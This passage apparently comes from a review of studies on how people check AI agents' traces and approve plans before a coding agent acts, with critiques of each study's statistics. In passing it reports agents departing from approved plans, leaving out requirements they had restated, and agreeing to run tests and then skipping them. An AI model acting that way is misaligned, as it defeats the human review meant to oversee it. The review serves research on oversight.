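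*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain log of a coding agent's work with a graph of its steps that marked failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log. They were also faster with the graph, taking 44 seconds compared with 100.

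This seems to contradict Grunde-McLaughlin's second study, in which the flowchart did worst. But people who are asked where an error lies know that there is one and what to look for, as in the cognitive fit experiments. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to decide whether anything was wrong. The red marks also cover only actions that the software recorded as failures. A guessed ticket price would not be red and might look safer for that reason, like an unmarked area on a mammogram.

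*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers drawn from a document. People worked faster with either the relevant passages or an explanation by the AI than with the document alone. But the explanation made them rely more on the AI, which was associated with catching fewer of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. This is a reason to show reviewers the aquarium's price page rather than a sentence about it.

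The later experiment closest to the subject of format is by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They showed 50 people AI solutions to the same problems in six formats, some with a planted error, and recorded both how often people located the error and how often they reported one in a sound solution. Three of the formats show the main pattern:

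| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, one after another | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People located far fewer errors with the most popular format, which began with a plan, than with plain steps. They also raised more false alarms with it, so greater caution cannot explain why plain steps did better. A sensible plan at the top may persuade people in the same way as a flowchart, but that would not explain the extra false alarms, which suggest that people also found this format harder to follow.

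Each person saw each format only once in this part of the experiment, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments. The AI also wrote a new solution for each format, with different wording and length, and some planted errors may have been easier to spot than others. People saw all six solutions to one problem in a row, so they could have noticed an error by remembering a correct version, which someone reviewing a single trace cannot do.

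## Approving plans written by AI assistants

The people who checked the web-browsing agent's traces saw its work only after it had finished, whereas in plan mode an agent shows the user a plan and waits for approval before it changes anything. Studies of plan mode are the closest evidence on how people review automated plans, although none of the four main ones presented the same plan in different formats. Two included flawed plans and measured whether people noticed the flaws. The other two recorded people's behavior and preferences.

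### How plan mode works

Suppose a website lets people save bookmarks, and its developer wants them to be able to recover the ones they delete. With a coding agent, the work might go like this:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks for a Trash page and adds that deleted bookmarks should not appear anywhere else on the site |
| Exploration | The agent reads the code that stores, deletes and displays bookmarks, but cannot change it |
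| Proposed plan | The agent asks how long to keep deleted bookmarks, then lists the changes it intends to make |
| Revision | The developer asks for a label with the number of days left, and the agent rewrites the plan |
| Approval | The developer accepts the plan |
| Execution | The agent edits the code and runs tests |

The final plan might be:

> 1. When someone deletes a bookmark, record the date and keep the bookmark for 30 days.
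> 2. Hide bookmarks with a deletion date from the home page, lists and tags.
> 3. Add a Trash page that shows how many days each bookmark has left.
> 4. Add buttons there to restore a bookmark or erase it for good.

The agent's plan omits the search page, so people who search the site will still find bookmarks they have deleted. A developer who compares step 2 with the request has a fair chance of noticing the omission, but one who only checks whether the steps make sense may miss it because the listed steps are sensible.

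*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan modes of five AI tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, in June 2026. All five stopped the agent from making edits during planning, let it ask questions first, and left the user to decide when to switch modes.

An agent may not follow a plan even after a user approves it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis by Liu and others of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had received. Good plans helped the agents solve problems, but poor ones led to worse results than no plan. A user who approves a bad plan may therefore get worse results than one who never asked for a plan.

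### How developers read plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who use coding agents, nine of them at large software companies. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or passed them through. One read a page at most. Another said they had learned from repeated requests for confirmation to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Five interviewees had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code afterwards. That can be a sensible way to work. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, so for this person approving the plan meant little more than asking to see the code. Another barely looked at the finished code because they had already seen the plan. Relying on the plan in this way is safe only if the developer reads it carefully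 and the agent follows it, but a third interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

Interviewees also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request more than whether its proposal would work. One plan was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its own wiki. The restriction appeared in neither the request nor the plan, like the café's opening hours in the lunch example. Another interviewee said that some restrictions exist only "in someone's head".

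The researchers recruited the ten participants through their professional networks and relied on what participants said about their own habits. These accounts can show that developers sometimes approve plans without reading them, but not how often.

### What an 82% approval rate leaves out

A coding system called HULA proposes which files to change and how, and an engineer must approve this plan before the system writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans, which seems to offer a larger-scale measure. They took the figure from *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, a 2025 paper by Takerngsaksiri and others on the system's use at work.

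The 82% is a share of the plans that HULA generated, so it excludes requests for which the system failed to produce one. Like any approval rate, it also does not measure how carefully people checked. Suppose 18 of every 100 plans are flawed. An engineer who rejects exactly those 18 approves 82%, but so does one who rejects 18 at random and catches only about three of the flawed plans.

Engineers also mean different things by approval. Some may have judged the plan correct, while others, like the interviewee who spent five minutes on plans, may have intended to judge the code instead.

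### Plausible plans with known flaws

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online were given six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or exchanging money, with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers knew in advance that three of the six plans were flawed, all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered relatively risky.

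In the experiment, one group could edit the plan, another could supervise each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted that the plan could give a correct result. The table shows how many of the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted each one, combining the published averages for their two groups. The last column shows how often the result was correct for the 63 who also could not supervise the actions.

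| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book two flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. If distrust counts as rejection, their d′ was roughly zero, meaning they could not tell the two kinds of plan apart.

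But that calculation is harsher than the evidence justifies. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted anything below 5 as flawed, while the participants answered a question about results. The credit card plan scored 3 and still led to the right result for most people, so trusting it was reasonable. The Japan plan scored 5, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so a reviewer who judged that plan correctly could still have approved a task that went wrong.

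The currency exchanges are the clearest case of over-reliance. The assistant could perform only one action for each main step, but its plan put two actions into one step, so it left out one of the transactions every time. "Buy the euros and sell the dollars" is a sensible instruction to a person, and it fails only because of how the assistant turns steps into actions. A tutorial had explained the limit of one action per step, but 84% trusted the plan anyway. People who approve plans for software may have to know how the software will interpret them, which was not an issue for the pilots judging a computer's route.

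Letting people edit the plans did not help them judge which to trust, and it had mixed effects on the plans. Editing raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and its share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the ratings of all three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, correct results fell from about 92% to 79%. Wrongly editing a sound plan can introduce an error that nobody else will check, whereas wrongly rejecting it mostly wastes time.

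People who supervised the actions did better on the trip to Japan, where they could correct the choice of itinerary, but only about 23% of them got a correct result. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups got correct results between 47% and 56% of the time, and neither involvement in planning nor involvement in execution reliably improved this. People who were involved in either also reported more mental strain.

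GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and current assistants would be unlikely to mishandle two transactions in one step. Their mistakes are probably rarer and harder to see. The experiment still shows that people can approve a plan that never works, even when they are given a tutorial and a small bonus for good results.

### Questions that make people think

A designer could try to slow reviewers down by making them answer a question before they approve a plan. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds on 214 people, who each reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks and the drafts the AI had produced from those plans. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step when analysing product reviews, a missing step when reorganising the minutes of a meeting, and irrelevant steps when summarising a news article. Each error also affected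 the draft, so people could notice it in either the plan or the draft.

Applied to the lunch plan, the two kinds of question might look like this:

| Kind | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What did the assistant assume when it planned to collect the food on Friday? | That the café is open on Fridays |
| What if | Which step matters most, and what would happen if it failed? | Collecting the food, because there would be no lunch |

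One group of participants answered a question about assumptions, another answered a "what if" question, and a third answered both. A fourth group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or, for the two sound plans, reported none.

Over-reliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with "what if" questions. That difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), and the published effect size implies a gap of very roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was significant, so the pairwise tests don't show that either kind of question worked better than a "Proceed" button with no questions.

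People who answered assumption questions also rejected the fewest sound plans, although the differences were not significant. This is mildly encouraging, because people who had only become stricter would have caught more errors but also rejected more sound plans.

Ghosh and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for differences between people and tasks, and its results seem to contradict the simpler results. The table lists the groups from most to least accurate before adjustment.

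| Questions | People | Adjusted accuracy as published | The same figures if the model counted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the unadjusted results, with assumption questions last. Compared with no questions, assumption questions were associated with less than half the odds of an accurate response (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's results as consistent with the unadjusted ones.

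The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes when it should have predicted correct answers. Undoing this reversal would restore the order of the groups, as the last column shows. The reversal would also explain why people were less accurate on plans with errors in the raw data, but more accurate on those plans in the model. If this is right, the model is evidence that assumption questions work better than no questions. But the paper reports no such reversal, and its corrected comparison of the two gives a p of 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with 0.002. Until someone reanalyses the data, it is unclear whether assumption questions help at all.

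Uneven dropout may also have favoured the group given assumption questions. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, but only 45 people finished with assumption questions, compared with 60 who had no questions. If the least patient people dropped out, those who remained would have been more careful on average.

The assumption questions also differed in content from the "what if" questions. An AI model wrote their multiple-choice answers, which gave a possible assumption behind each step and a false alternative. A reviewer who reads "the café is open on Fridays" among the options has learned what to check. The "what if" questions used the same template for every plan and gave no such hint. A fairer test would show one group the list of assumptions beside the plan and have another group answer questions about those assumptions.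 This could show whether people benefit from answering or just from reading the list.

The researchers interviewed 12 other people while they tried the questions. Five looked at the draft before the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. Both kinds of question made people go back to steps they had skipped. One participant was unsure how to begin checking a draft until an assumption question led them to notice that the AI was relying on information it did not have.

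### A structured plan for programmers

The most elaborate attempt to change how a plan looks is Waypoint, which Felder and colleagues built after their interviews. It works with existing coding agents and instructs them to write plans in a fixed structure. Part of the plan for the Trash page might look like this:

> **Assumption 1:** People reach bookmarks only through the home page, lists and tags.
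> *Not checked in the code. If false, deleted bookmarks will still appear elsewhere.*
>
> **Decision 1:** Keep deleted bookmarks where they are and mark them with a date.
> *Rejected alternative: move them to separate storage.*
>
> **Finished when:**
> ☐ A deleted bookmark disappears from the home page, lists and tags
> ☐ Restoring a bookmark brings back its tags

The developer can reject an assumption, attach a comment to any passage, edit the text or add a condition to the list at the end. Technical details are collapsed until someone opens them. The plan also lists what the agent inspected and what it could not access.

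In this form, the first assumption is close to a direct question to the developer about the search page. But the agent will list it only if it recognises that it has assumed something. Waypoint has the agent reread its draft for unstated assumptions, which may help. An agent that overlooked the search page could still leave it out of both the assumptions and the final conditions. The plan would then look more thorough than the four plain steps without being any better.

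Sixteen people, mostly developers with five years' experience or less, planned two features for a real bookmark manager: a Trash page much like the one above and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other, in a balanced order. They could revise a plan until they thought the agent could carry it out reliably.

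Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary plan modes (p = 0.001), including the time the agents spent rewriting. People sent plans back equally often, 21 times with each, but asked for more each time. The researchers split their comments into individual requests:

| What people asked for or said | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
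| Corrections to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| A particular way of building it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| A change in the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about how the agent should work | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

People made 73 requests for changes or clarification with Waypoint and 46 with the ordinary modes, not counting approvals and instructions to the agent. The extra time people spent with Waypoint may partly explain the difference, since they made fewer requests per minute with it. With Waypoint, a larger share of their comments concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and a smaller share concerned making the plan readable.

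People were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, rating this 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38 (p = 0.035). They felt more in control and better able to judge the agent's assumptions. Of the 16 participants, 15 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. With 16 people and three questions each, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement.

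The greater willingness is good news only if the plans were better, which the experiment cannot show. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not measure how many errors people found. Agents carried out all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the tests for its feature, but so did all 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. One version passed even though it lacked the web and mobile changes in its plan, so the tests were too lenient to separate good work from bad. As with the displays of agents' traces, people may have become more confident without becoming more accurate, or their confidence may have been justified.

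One result suggests a practical benefit. The researchers checked whether the finished code fulfilled 51 requests from participants. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests from Waypoint sessions and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. In most of the ordinary-session failures, the agent had agreed to do a test or check and then skipped it. But Waypoint also told agents to record evidence for each condition as they worked, so the difference probably reflects how agents carried out the plans more than how people reviewed them.

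Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in how agents wrote the plans, how people saw and commented on them, and how agents carried them out. An experimenter could test the effect of format alone by planting a false assumption in one Waypoint plan, then showing the plan to some developers in its usual form and to others as plain paragraphs with the same sentences.

### Plans that people prefer

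People also liked having a plan in an experiment where it made little difference to the results. Kumar and colleagues asked 24 spreadsheet users to do two tasks with an AI agent in Excel, such as making a personal budget or choosing a holiday from a large table. The agent started work on one task immediately, but for the other it first asked questions, proposed up to seven one-sentence steps and waited.

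Participants rated the version with a plan higher on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration. The spreadsheets had similar content, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with planning, 23 without). Working with a plan took slightly longer, 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8. The preference for planning was clearer when people were making something new than when they were analysing data. People who liked to try things and adjust them often found planning a nuisance.

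Only ten of the 24 participants changed the agent's first plan, and only two edited its steps directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Kumar and colleagues think such controls are valuable even when nobody uses them, because they make people feel in charge. That feeling may be harmless when people are working on spreadsheets, but it could lead someone approving a consequential plan to check it less.

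The low number of changes does not prove that people were careless, however, because there may have been little left to correct. They had already answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they expressed came from those answers. Without planning, they expressed 41% of their requirements only after seeing the agent's edits. The questions led people to make decisions earlier, when changes are easier to make. The researchers did not plant any bad steps, so the study could not show whether people would notice one. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel based on this study.

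According to Felder and colleagues' summary, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur et al., EMNLP 2025) found that the plans people prefer are not reliably the ones that help them carry out a task. Those plans were for people to follow, so the finding may not extend to plans that people approve for a machine.

Similarly, in the experiment on forcing questions, people rated the combination of assumption and "what if" questions significantly more helpful than either kind alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues also say that people found "what if" questions more helpful than assumption questions, but their data do not support this. The ratings did not differ significantly, and six of the 12 interviewees preferred assumption questions, while four preferred "what if" questions. A company choosing between two plan displays would learn more from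 testing whether employees catch a few known errors planted in test plans than from asking them which display they like.
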